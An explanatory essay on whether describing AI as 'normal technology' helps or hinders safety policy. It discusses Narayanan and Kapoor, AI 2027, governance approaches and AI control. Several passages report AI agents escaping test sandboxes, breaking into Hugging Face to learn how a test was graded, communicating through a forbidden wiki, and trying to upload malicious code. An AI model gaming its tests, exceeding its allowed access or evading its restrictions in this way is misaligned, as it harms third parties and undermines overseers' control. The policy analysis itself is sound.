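# Does Describing Advanced AI as Ordinary Technology Help or Hinder Safety Policy?

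## The two descriptions of AI and how a description can affect policy

Researchers disagree about what kind of technology artificial intelligence (AI) is, and this leads them to disagree about how governments should handle it. In the ordinary-technology framing, AI is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, whose effects will come gradually and which people can keep under control. In the discontinuity framing, AI may break with the pattern of earlier technologies by becoming superhuman and accelerating its own development. A framing can affect policy because it makes some of a subject's features, causes and remedies more prominent than others. An official who compares AI to electricity will think of wiring codes, product liability and utility regulators, but one who compares it to a new and more intelligent species will see little use in most of these tools.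 People disagree about whether the ordinary-technology framing leads to better or worse safety policy, and the disagreement grew sharper during 2026.

One reason was a run of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the test environments of OpenAI and Anthropic and attacked other organisations' computers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two Princeton computer scientists who champion the ordinary-technology framing, observed in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that AI safety researchers mostly saw a crisis of alignment, while cybersecurity practitioners mostly saw companies that had skipped basic precautions. Alignment is the effort to train AI systems to behave as their developers and users intend. The two interpretations lead to different remedies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the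 frontier", meaning to slow AI progress deliberately. The economics writer Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reported that almost every safety discussion he came across centred on whether AI would soon improve itself and whether to slow down because of it, and he doubted that this was the right discussion to have. In October, the notes to *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, described what kind of technology AI is as the central question in America's AI debates.

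### AI as normal technology

The best-known statement of the ordinary-technology framing is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet, and they do not mean it to play down AI's impact. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

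"AI as Normal Technology" presents the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. These need different kinds of support. Anyone can compare the description with the systems now in use, but it will take years to learn whether the prediction is right. The prescription doesn't follow from either without some view of how much harm being wrong would cause.

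The prediction assumes that a technology affects the economy in stages. Researchers invent methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Firms turn the methods into products. People and organisations then decide to use the products, and use spreads through the economy, a process economists call diffusion. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in methods need not produce equally sudden effects. The main example is the electric dynamo, which had no visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and their ways of organising work around electricity.

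The main policy claim also depends on this sequence. In a restatement five months later, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which leaves many points at which to intervene. They called this causal picture the core of the thesis and said that anyone who shares it subscribes to the thesis, whatever they expect of AI's particular effects. They also called it a very weak claim. In the original essay, they had made the bolder prediction that transformative effects would take decades. A legislator who hears the phrase "normal technology" cannot tell whether it refers to the weaker claim, which is hard to dispute, or the bolder one, which could prove plainly false.

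The incidents of 2026 were evidence against even the modest version, because they happened during testing, before anyone had deployed the models. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise in development and evaluation, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They maintained their claim of continuity, pointing out that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

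The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends that governments build resilience in advance, so that society can withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. It opposes nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. These include licences to build models, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The essay also distinguishes speculative risks, whose true level may be zero and which further research could settle. Its example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of striking the Earth in 2032, before more measurements resolved the matter. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation now will reveal whether it is going to happen. The essay classes catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers'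 intent with disastrous results, as a speculative risk.

### AI 2027 and the break with precedent

The usual reference for the discontinuity framing is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. As the political scientist Henry Farrell summarises it in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, companies bet on using AI to speed up AI research, the improved systems speed it up further, and within a few years the models surpass human ability. As this happens, the models begin to escape human control, perhaps by exploiting the rivalry between the United States and China. In the good ending, people barely stay in control.

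The scenario centers on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, predicts that this loop will begin within two to ten years. The reply agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will take over AI research gradually, and adds that "there are no discontinuities in our model". But exponential progress can be continuous and still be fast enough to break with the historical pattern. If AI goes from assisting researchers to outclassing them in a few years, regulators will not get the decades they had with electricity, and precedent will not be much of a guide.

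Both camps expect the automation of research to be gradual, but they disagree mainly about whose adoption of AI matters. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on hospitals, courts and factories, which change slowly, while the AI Futures Project focuses on AI companies, the government and the military. An AI company can use its newest model on its own research without having to satisfy an outside regulator or win over staff, so slow adoption in hospitals doesn't hold it back.

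In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three claims: that AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the ablest humans, and that the world will change radically very soon afterwards. A reader can accept the first claim and doubt the other two. Narayanan and Kapoor took roughly that position in 2025, writing that their framework would hold even if AI came to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. In July 2026, in a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement. According to his outline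 of the talk, he is not very worried about that prospect. Still, this exception is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that the framework would survive self-improvement, unless he means only self-improvement that is unusually abrupt. A law written for ordinary technology with such an exception would also need some way to tell when the exception applied.

There are other descriptions of AI. Farrell, for example, calls language models a "social technology", grouping them with markets and bureaucracies as systems through which a society processes information.

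### Three questions that people run together

The debate involves three questions, each of which needs different evidence. Measurements of AI's capabilities and spread bear on whether AI is an ordinary technology. Experiments that show different wordings to comparable groups of people bear on whether calling it one changes what voters and officials support. The only evidence on whether the policies they then adopt are any better is the record of what governments did and what came of it.

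People easily confuse these questions. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be so, but it would only explain why the essay spread, and the essay could still be right about AI. Narayanan's own phrase, "correct and useful", combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) argues that the most urgent disputes over AI policy stem from disagreement about whether AI is normal. He is probably right about what drives many of the people involved. But agreeing on the facts might not end the dispute, since two people who both put the chance of runaway self-improvement at one in ten can still disagree about whether that justifies a licensing regime.

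A true description can also do harm if its label misleads people. Narayanan and Kapoor had to explain that "normal" did not mean "nothing to see here, move along", and they accepted that the word may have misled readers. They wrote that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology", but that this would not have signalled their opposition to the view of AI as an exception to everything. Most officials who encounter the phrase will never read the essay, so its effect on them depends on what "normal" means in everyday speech. Conversely, a false description can lead to sensible policy, for example if a government spends heavily on protecting hospitals and power grids from cyberattack because it wrongly expects superintelligence in 2028.

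### How a description reaches policy

The most obvious way a description of AI can affect policy is through public opinion. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) argues that the vocabulary of AI misdirects public concern and derails legal frameworks, and he blames both utopians and those who predict rogue machine minds. One of his examples is "hallucination", the standard word for a chatbot's false statements. The word suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth and has lapsed, although the system produces true and false sentences by the same process. The example makes it plausible that words shape what people think AI is, but examples cannot establish that words also shape which laws people support.

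Legislators reason by analogy, and the analogy they choose limits the policies they consider before drafting begins. People often compare AI to nuclear weapons, which suggests treaties and control of materials. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, nuclear power is a better comparison for accidents, because the damage falls mostly on the country that was careless and there was no arms race. This comparison suggests inspectors and operating standards, which are also strict measures. Nuclear power is about as heavily licensed as any industry, so an ordinary technology need not be lightly regulated.

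How AI is described can affect liability in court. American tort law, which governs compensation for harm, treats some activities, such as blasting with explosives, as "abnormally dangerous". Anyone who carries on such an activity must pay for the resulting harm, even if they were not at fault. A judge who thinks of AI as just another kind of software is unlikely to put it in this category.

Renaming AI does little to change policy unless someone attaches legal consequences to the new name, as a US order showed in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The term comes from the discontinuity camp, but the order applies it to all AI, including ordinary office software. The lawyer Dickey noted in *AI by any other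 name?* that existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being. Trump did give his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. But even as the government adopted this more dramatic name, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. By 6 December some agencies were still writing "AI", and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that people were still confused about what the new term meant.

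Budgets are the last way a description can affect policy, and the oldest in this field. Sinha recounts that John McCarthy and his colleagues introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding proposal, largely to set their project apart from cybernetics, then the dominant school. The current dispute is over how to spend safety funding. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that research concentrates on what models could do and neglects how criminals and other attackers use them. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan added that extra money would achieve more in control, which means restricting and supervising what agents can do, than in alignment. The AI Futures Project argues that control without alignment is not enough. A funding agency dividing a fixed sum between control and alignment is choosing between descriptions of AI, whether or not it realizes it.

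### Four ways to govern a new technology

Lawyers distinguish ex ante rules, which apply before harm occurs, from ex post rules, which apply after it. In *Resilience*, the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017) use this distinction to sort the governance of emerging technologies into four approaches, and Narayanan and Kapoor use their classification.

In risk analysis, regulators use the available science to estimate the size of a risk before harm occurs, then reduce it to an acceptable or cost-effective level. Most agencies prefer this method because it lets them compare risks, but it relies on assumptions where data are missing. For dioxins and furans, two families of toxic chemicals, estimates drawn from the same experiments have differed by a factor of 1,600. The nearest equivalent in AI is testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release.

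Precaution is also ex ante, and it is stricter because it keeps a technology restricted until someone has shown it to be safe. European Union law has adopted the principle widely, but American law has hardly adopted it at all. Marchant and Stevens argue that its most basic flaw is that it usually ignores what people lose by going without the technology. A precautionary AI law might require a licence to train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The law might identify the models it covers by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which extra duties apply.

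Liability is the familiar ex post approach, in which whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards, so no one has to forecast it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, liability is better than ex ante methods for AI, but causation may be uncertain and the threat of lawsuits may discourage development.

Marchant and Stevens divide the tools of resilience into procedural ones, such as monitoring products after they reach the market and giving laws an expiry date, and substantive ones, such as stockpiles, back-up regulatory programmes and kill switches. They class resilience as ex post because it operates after harm has happened, though they grant that it often needs advance planning. Narayanan and Kapoor describe it as a mixture of ex ante and ex post. The difference is mostly verbal, but governments have to fund resilience before a disaster happens.

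Marchant and Stevens want a mix of all four approaches. According to a summary of their article from their own law school, ASU College of Law, resilience measures "cannot and should not" replace risk analysis and precaution entirely. The article adds, in a parenthesis, that the case for ex ante precaution is much stronger where the likely risks are serious and irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the article for the view that ex ante methods suit AI badly because nobody can ascertain the risks before deployment. Both points are fair readings of the article, but they favor opposite approaches. Which of them should govern AI depends on whether a society could recover from AI's worst harms, and the two descriptions of AI disagree about that.

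### What counts as helping

Judging whether a description helps safety policy requires a standard that does not assume either description is correct. The standard used here is whether the resulting policy lowers the chance and severity of serious harm, can be enforced, and lasts politically. Serious harm has to include both catastrophe and the large, slow damage that most concerns Narayanan and Kapoor, such as mass surveillance, lost livelihoods and power concentrated in a few firms. Counting only human extinction would favor the discontinuity camp from the start, and ignoring it would favor their opponents.

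The standard should include enforcement because a rule offers little protection if dangerous actors can ignore it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay raises this objection to licensing, and adds that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. The standard should also include political durability because safety laws have to last after the alarm that produced them fades. The same essay describes how California's AI safety bill united its opponents in 2024, bringing together companies protecting their interests and scholars who thought the state was restricting people's freedom based on premises they did not share. A law that only one camp supports is vulnerable whenever the other gains influence.

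A policy can do well on one part and badly on another, and how well it does can also depend on how AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their 2025 essay that restricting access to powerful models might help contain a superintelligence but would worsen the risks of ordinary AI by concentrating the market, while encouraging open models would do the reverse. Each policy therefore needs to be judged both for a future in which AI turns out to be ordinary and for one in which it does not.

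## The case that the ordinary-technology description helps

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety does not depend on AI spreading slowly. Slow diffusion supports their forecast for jobs and economic growth, but an attacker can use a new model on the day it appears. They acknowledged this in a May 2026 follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which answered Thompson, who had accepted their account of the labour market but rejected that of the risks. He thought AI was acquiring dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and that this justified "extraordinary" rules to keep some products off the market. They replied that the danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

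Proponents of the ordinary-technology framing argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom for reasons that many reasonable people reject. They also argue that restricting access to AI would not work for long and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies. In their view, defences placed close to the target work against any attacker, with or without AI, so a government that cannot tell which future is coming should put most of its effort into those defences. Someone could accept all of this and still expect AI to transform the economy within ten years.

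### Rules that people with other beliefs can accept

The first premise, drawn from liberal political philosophy, is that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies this premise to AI policy. Licensing AI models needs a stronger justification than funding research on defences, because only licensing limits freedom. The essay argues that forecasts of superintelligence can't supply that justification, because experts have split into camps whose differences further evidence probably won't settle, and because the probabilities they quote are personal judgements. It recommends that policymakers prefer measures that people with very different values can accept, and that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind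 them prove wrong.

But this argument treats leaving AI alone as the neutral choice. Someone who believes that a company's next model could kill them can also ask what justifies exposing them to that risk. Governments also act on disputed forecasts fairly often, as when a health ministry closes schools in the first weeks of an epidemic, before the experts agree. And the freedom at stake is mostly a company's freedom to build and sell a product, which liberal states limit more readily than speech or worship. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the principle is open to debate. They rely instead on the practical point that people resist laws whose premises they don't share, as many did with California's bill in 2024.

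The stronger argument for describing AI as ordinary technology is practical. The description helps safety policy when it supplies reasons for a rule that people can accept whether or not they expect superintelligence. A legislator could defend a duty to contain AI agents by appealing to a theory of superintelligence, or by pointing out that agents have already broken into other companies' computers. Only the second reason will persuade someone who finds the idea of superintelligence incoherent. The description helps less with a rule such as a fixed ceiling on training computation, which is hard to defend to anyone who doesn't expect a discontinuity in AI development.

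### Limiting who can have powerful AI

The second premise is that nonproliferation would fail. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods in full. The cost of training a leading model is insignificant for a government or a rich company, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering it. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands would therefore take more international coordination than governments have ever managed.

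Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with nuclear weapons in their May follow-up. Nuclear control has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It has been at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and that adversaries, especially states, can match the most capable models within months.

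The contrast with uranium is slightly overstated, because training a frontier model also has a physical bottleneck. It takes a huge number of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and this is why the United States restricts their export. Limiting the supply of chips does much less to stop people from obtaining a model that already exists, because anyone can copy its weights once somebody has published or stolen them. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree. But they doubt that the controls keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, since open-weight models and the access that leading companies sell leave the public at most a few months behind the frontier.

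"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that nonproliferation would do harm even if it succeeded. If thousands of products run on the same few models, a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it. The paper cites the worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, that struck Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when most of the world's computers ran it. A society that relied on restriction would also have few other defenses if a model's weights leaked or an adversary learned to train its own. And only employees of the few permitted companies would have the deep access to frontier models that safety research requires.

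The Knight First Amendment Institute essay extends this objection to a "nonproliferation mindset", which shifts control from the people who use AI to governments and model developers. A developer with this mindset might let a model decide which requests are safe, and might give it a user's search history to help it judge the user's intentions. The essay argues that such measures give AI the autonomy and access that would make a superintelligence dangerous. This is a good argument against those measures, but it does not apply to others the essay lists, such as removing hazardous knowledge from a model or stopping customers from retraining it, because these give the model no extra power.

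The value of a few months' lead depends on what defenders can do with it. A software company that gets a powerful model early can search its own code for flaws and release fixes before criminals run the same search. Defenders can keep this lead as long as they get every new frontier model first. But a small hospital with ten-year-old equipment and no security staff gains almost nothing from it. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree that a lead helps. They write that voluntary testing before release, if done well, could shift the balance toward defenders by giving them time to prepare, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

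They conclude that investing in resilience is urgent because restriction can gain a few months at most. That follows, but it means restriction and resilience complement each other. The two compete only if restriction distracts governments from building sturdier defences, as the 2025 essay says it does. That is a claim about how governments behave, so the laws they have passed and the work they have funded are better evidence on it than any argument about AI.

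### Defences close to the target

The third premise is that the best place to stop an attack is often far from the AI model. Phishing emails trick people into giving up passwords, and a filter can catch them by checking who sent them and where their links lead, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. A company that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus without knowing how the customer came up with the request.

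Biological weapons are the hardest case for the ordinary-technology description, and its proponents make an unusually strong claim about them. They write that terrorists will probably find some use for language models, but that this doesn't make bioterrorism an AI risk, just as the presence of information about bioweapons online doesn't make it an internet risk. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a pathogen still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. The Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up lists measures aimed at these later steps, including better screening of DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in the safeguards.

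These defences work against any source of attack only if they don't rely on attackers being unskilled or few. A filter that looks for clumsy spelling will miss a fluent message from a chatbot. A DNA company that compares orders with a list of known pathogens may miss a harmful sequence that an AI system has newly designed. The follow-up addresses some of this by suggesting that defenders use AI to judge how risky new compounds are. But knowing which defences still work requires studying what AI can do. The 2025 essay warns that it would be "highly counterproductive" to reframe existing risks as AI risks and prioritise AI-specific remedies. That seems too sweeping when AI is changing how well the existing remedies work.

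Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence that the approach works is the history of cybersecurity. The internet made new kinds of attack possible, and worms did billions of dollars of damage. Software makers responded by improving browsers and operating systems, distributing fixes faster and paying outsiders to report flaws, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Much of the search for flaws also became automated. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that such tools have been "superhuman" at finding vulnerabilities for years, and that they became a standard part of defence even though anyone could download them. Defenders could use them more effectively because they had fuller access to their own systems.

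The comparison with earlier tools such as fuzzers holds for finding flaws but is weaker for exploiting them. A fuzzer finds a crash, and a skilled person must then work out whether an attacker could use it. The AI agents of 2026 carried out break-ins themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in September that cyberattack has unique properties that let agents do it autonomously, which is a real difference from the earlier tools. The earlier transition was also damaging. By their own account, teenagers took down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government intervention might plausibly have reduced the harm.

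Some security professionals believe that attackers now have the advantage. In March, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reported that three prominent figures in the field, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, thought AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. If they are right, having the same tools as the attacker is not enough, because an attacker needs only one unfixed bug, while a defender has to fix all the important ones and get users to install the fixes. By August, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks were warning that criminals were already using AI to speed up attacks beyond what modern defences could handle (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries*). The company sells defences, so it has an interest in saying this. But the two warnings agree, and neither fits the assumption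 that better tools favour the defender.

Kapoor and Narayanan have moved in the same direction. In 2025 they wrote that advances in automated bug-finding tend to favour defenders, and that restricting such capabilities would be counterproductive unless the balance changed. In May 2026 they wrote that AI might upset the balance. By September they found this plausible enough to call for urgent action. They also admitted that they had underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking because they had underplayed how unevenly its abilities develop. Their 2025 argument against restricting models that are good at hacking depended on defenders keeping the advantage, so it is now weaker, but their point that such restrictions are hard to enforce is unaffected.

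### Four groups of resilience measures

The 2025 essay recommends preparing society for shocks such as the theft of a model's weights or a sudden jump in what attackers can do. It sorts resilience measures into four groups and discusses how well each would work if AI turned out not to be ordinary technology.

| Group | Examples | If a superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still helps |
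| Preparing for defence and policymaking | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation | Still helps |
| Specific safeguards | Early-warning systems, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, reporting of harmful incidents, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers | Still helps |
| Spreading AI and authority widely | Competition, open model releases, wide availability of AI for defence, several regulators instead of one | Could make it harder to control |

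The paper calls the first three groups "no regret" policies and expresses hope that people on every side will support them. It acknowledges the danger in the fourth but still recommends pursuing it cautiously, while governments improve their readiness to change course if AI develops differently than the paper predicts.

That advice suits some measures in the fourth group better than others. A government can reunite authority it has divided among several regulators, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. A government that wanted to keep its options open would therefore treat the release of the most capable open-weight models differently from the rest of the group. The essay's advice to proceed cautiously includes no guidance on how to do this.

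The fourth premise, that resilience protects in more possible futures, is convincing for the first three groups. An early-warning system is useful whether the attacker is a criminal, a hostile state or an AI agent that has escaped its developer. But almost nothing in those groups conflicts with licensing or export controls, so a government could adopt all of it and restrict access as well. The argument weighs against restriction only to the extent that restriction causes harm, such as a more concentrated market. It also leaves out how bad each future would be. An early-warning system might do little against a superintelligence that had escaped control, and a policy that works in four futures out of five may still be the wrong choice if the fifth is catastrophic.

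### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Thompson had not defined "extraordinary" government action, so Kapoor and Narayanan defined it in the Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up. They place interventions on a spectrum using three criteria. An intervention is more extraordinary if it is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of expected harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, especially when a less restrictive alternative would do. It is also more extraordinary if it burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, as when a government stops a company from selling a useful tool because a few buyers might misuse it, or if it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention need not meet all three criteria, but the more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs.

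The definition usefully separates what a rule does from how a government makes it. A president's emergency order blocking a model's release based on a forecast would meet all three criteria. A licensing law that Congress debated and passed would probably meet only the first two, so a critic could not object that it had escaped democratic scrutiny.

The second mark is harder to apply. A law requiring DNA companies to screen their orders would burden firms that have nothing to do with terrorism, and would do so before any attack. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend such screening, even though the law would have two of the three marks. They could reasonably answer that screening costs little and hinders few legitimate customers. But that answer weighs the burden against the protection, and people who favour restrictions on AI models claim to do the same. The marks are more useful for deciding when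 a government should demand a stronger justification than for separating resilience from nonproliferation.

Much of the worry in the follow-up is about where restriction would lead. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from the public for longer than a few months would have to restrict open-weight models, then companies' sale of access to their own models, and then perhaps the publication of research. Kapoor and Narayanan see early signs of such control in the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and in rumours of licensing requirements. They ask people who want extraordinary measures to say how far they would go, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict researchers from moving between countries. They add that AI will not be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, so powers created for it would probably become permanent.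 Asking for limits is fair, and a proposal that named the capability it covered and its expiry date would largely meet the demand.

Supporters of the description cite two episodes from the 1990s as warnings. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also tried to restrict encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it, because criminals could use it to hide from the police. It imposed export controls, proposed that every product include a back door for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later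 rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

The encryption case differs from AI in important ways. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, and the government feared losing the ability to listen in, whereas a model that can break into computers can do damage directly. Encryption code was also so easy to copy that protesters printed an algorithm's source code on T-shirts to show how absurd it was to control it. A frontier model is much larger, and training one takes a building full of chips that a government can at least locate. Once someone publishes the weights, however, the two cases are much more alike, because the model is then easy to copy too.

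The bomb-making case is closer, because it too involves knowledge that can help someone kill. The law ended up punishing people who meant to help a crime. That works tolerably well when the police can find the culprit afterwards and the damage is limited, but it would help little after an engineered epidemic. Both episodes are good evidence that frightened governments turn to rules they later regret, and that the public can lose a great deal if those rules last. They are much weaker evidence about how much harm AI could do. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves give a counterexample, in which Americans accepted a permanent expansion of the FBI's surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

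### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were taking a test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to find out how the test would be graded. Later reports described OpenAI agents using an old wiki site to communicate with one another, which their restrictions forbade, and agents attacking a software repository to try to upload malicious code. The July break-in did not fit the argument's categories, because the 2025 essay dealt mainly with people who misuse AI, and nobody had told these agents to attack anyone.

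Commentators disagreed over whether to call the agents "rogue". The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejected the word in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), saying that the agent did what it was asked and that "its way out of it was to cheat, basically". *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, one of the people behind AI 2027, replied to such views that playing down a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. They can both be right about the facts, because an agent that breaks into another company to get a better score is in one sense following its instructions while badly violating their intent.

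In September, Kapoor and Narayanan tried to find a position between the two camps. They agreed with security practitioners that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions, and that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they wrote that controlling agents is not a solved problem, and that companies need to do more than apply thirty-year-old security practices. They called for research on better controls, work to turn existing research into usable tools, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools. They also want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They think standards for how AI companies organise themselves should be a key way to "pace the frontier", by which they mean, unlike Amodei, ending a culture of moving fast and breaking things.

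Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of an extraordinary intervention, published two months before the break-in, helps to explain why much of this is compatible with their earlier position. By September the harm had happened, so a rule requiring companies to contain their agents would no longer be purely precautionary. The companies' own agents had caused the harm, so the rule would burden the parties responsible. A containment law passed by a legislature would therefore have few of the three marks in that definition, even if it were strict.

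They still object to treating rogue agents as an open-ended danger. They would have governments identify particular risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and prepare for each. This gives officials specific problems to work on, but leaves them unprepared for any risk not on the list. In 2025, the list largely omitted risks that arise during testing.

The Hugging Face break-in offered some support for making AI widely available to defenders. The Torment Nexus' *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?* quotes an account of how the company investigated the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines, so that the attacker's data and the credentials it mentioned never left the company. A ban on open-weight models would have ruled this out. But the model helped with the investigation after the break-in had happened, and Hugging Face has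 far more AI expertise than most victims will. A school district with the same model, for example, would probably still need someone to run it.

Narayanan defended the view again in October on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*. According to a summary of the interview that a Free Republic forum user generated with ChatGPT, which may not capture his emphasis, he argued that a capable model does not automatically control anything, because people decide what it can access and what authority it has. He also traced some of the agents' behaviour to developers' training choices. Developers have trained agents to keep working at a problem for a long time, which is useful in science but dangerous when an agent has misunderstood its task. Narayanan suggested keeping that persistence for specialised uses and training other agents to ask a person when they are unsure.

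The weak point is the claim that people decide what a model can reach, since nobody decided to give OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face's servers. According to the same account, Narayanan's answer is better containment, through hardened test environments, real-time monitoring, and people who can interrupt an agent mid-task. But a test environment is software, so an agent good at finding software flaws may escape it. Narayanan accepts this and wants developers to test their containment against agents that can discover new vulnerabilities. Developers would have to repeat that test for each more capable model before running it.

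## The case that the ordinary-technology description hinders

An agent becomes harder to contain as it gets better at finding flaws in its container. The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor most about whether AI will soon improve itself. It expects self-improvement to produce systems that the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor propose can't contain. It agrees that auditing, monitoring and limits on access are valuable now, but regards them as early measures that give people time to find something better. A government that thinks of AI as ordinary technology may see no need for anything better, because it doesn't expect a technology to outgrow its safeguards.

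### Safeguards that work only on weak systems

The 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" treats alignment as one layer of protection among several. Narayanan and Kapoor credit it with making chatbots less harmful and slowing down casual troublemakers. But they think it is a mistake to judge safety research by whether it can guarantee that a superintelligence will share human values. If the test is whether the research helps developers and operators make accidents less likely, they write, the field has produced many ideas. On this view, alignment is an ordinary engineering problem in which partial success is useful. In their September 2025 guide, they went further, writing that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

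The AI Futures Project answers that ordinary cybersecurity depends on simplifying assumptions, all of which a hostile superintelligence would violate. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which nothing will stop, and not-Mossad, which a good password will probably stop. Ordinary defenders know which parts of their system they can trust, since a spam filter won't deliberately work against the person whose mail it sorts. They also assume that attackers spend less than a state would and can't overturn the legal order that protects their victims. Spy agencies can't rely on these assumptions either, so they work hard to find out whether their own employees secretly serve the other side. The Project compares that work to alignment.

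The comparison supports control as well as alignment. Spy agencies vet their officers, but they also tell each officer only what the job requires, because vetting sometimes fails. A developer that cannot fully trust its model needs both protections for the same reason. Unlike Mossad, which has money, staff and a state behind it, an AI system starts with whatever its operators have connected it to. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply builds on this difference, arguing that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a model cannot remove them by improving its own design.

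That reply assumes people will keep those limits in place. The 2025 essay predicts they will, because a system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The AI Futures Project points to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after the company released an untested update. The episode shows a large company skipping a basic check, though it doesn't refute the claim about important decisions, since Grok wasn't running anything as important as a hospital. After the Hugging Face break-in, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves called for more research on control. An official who had relied on their guide a year earlier would have seen little reason to fund that research.

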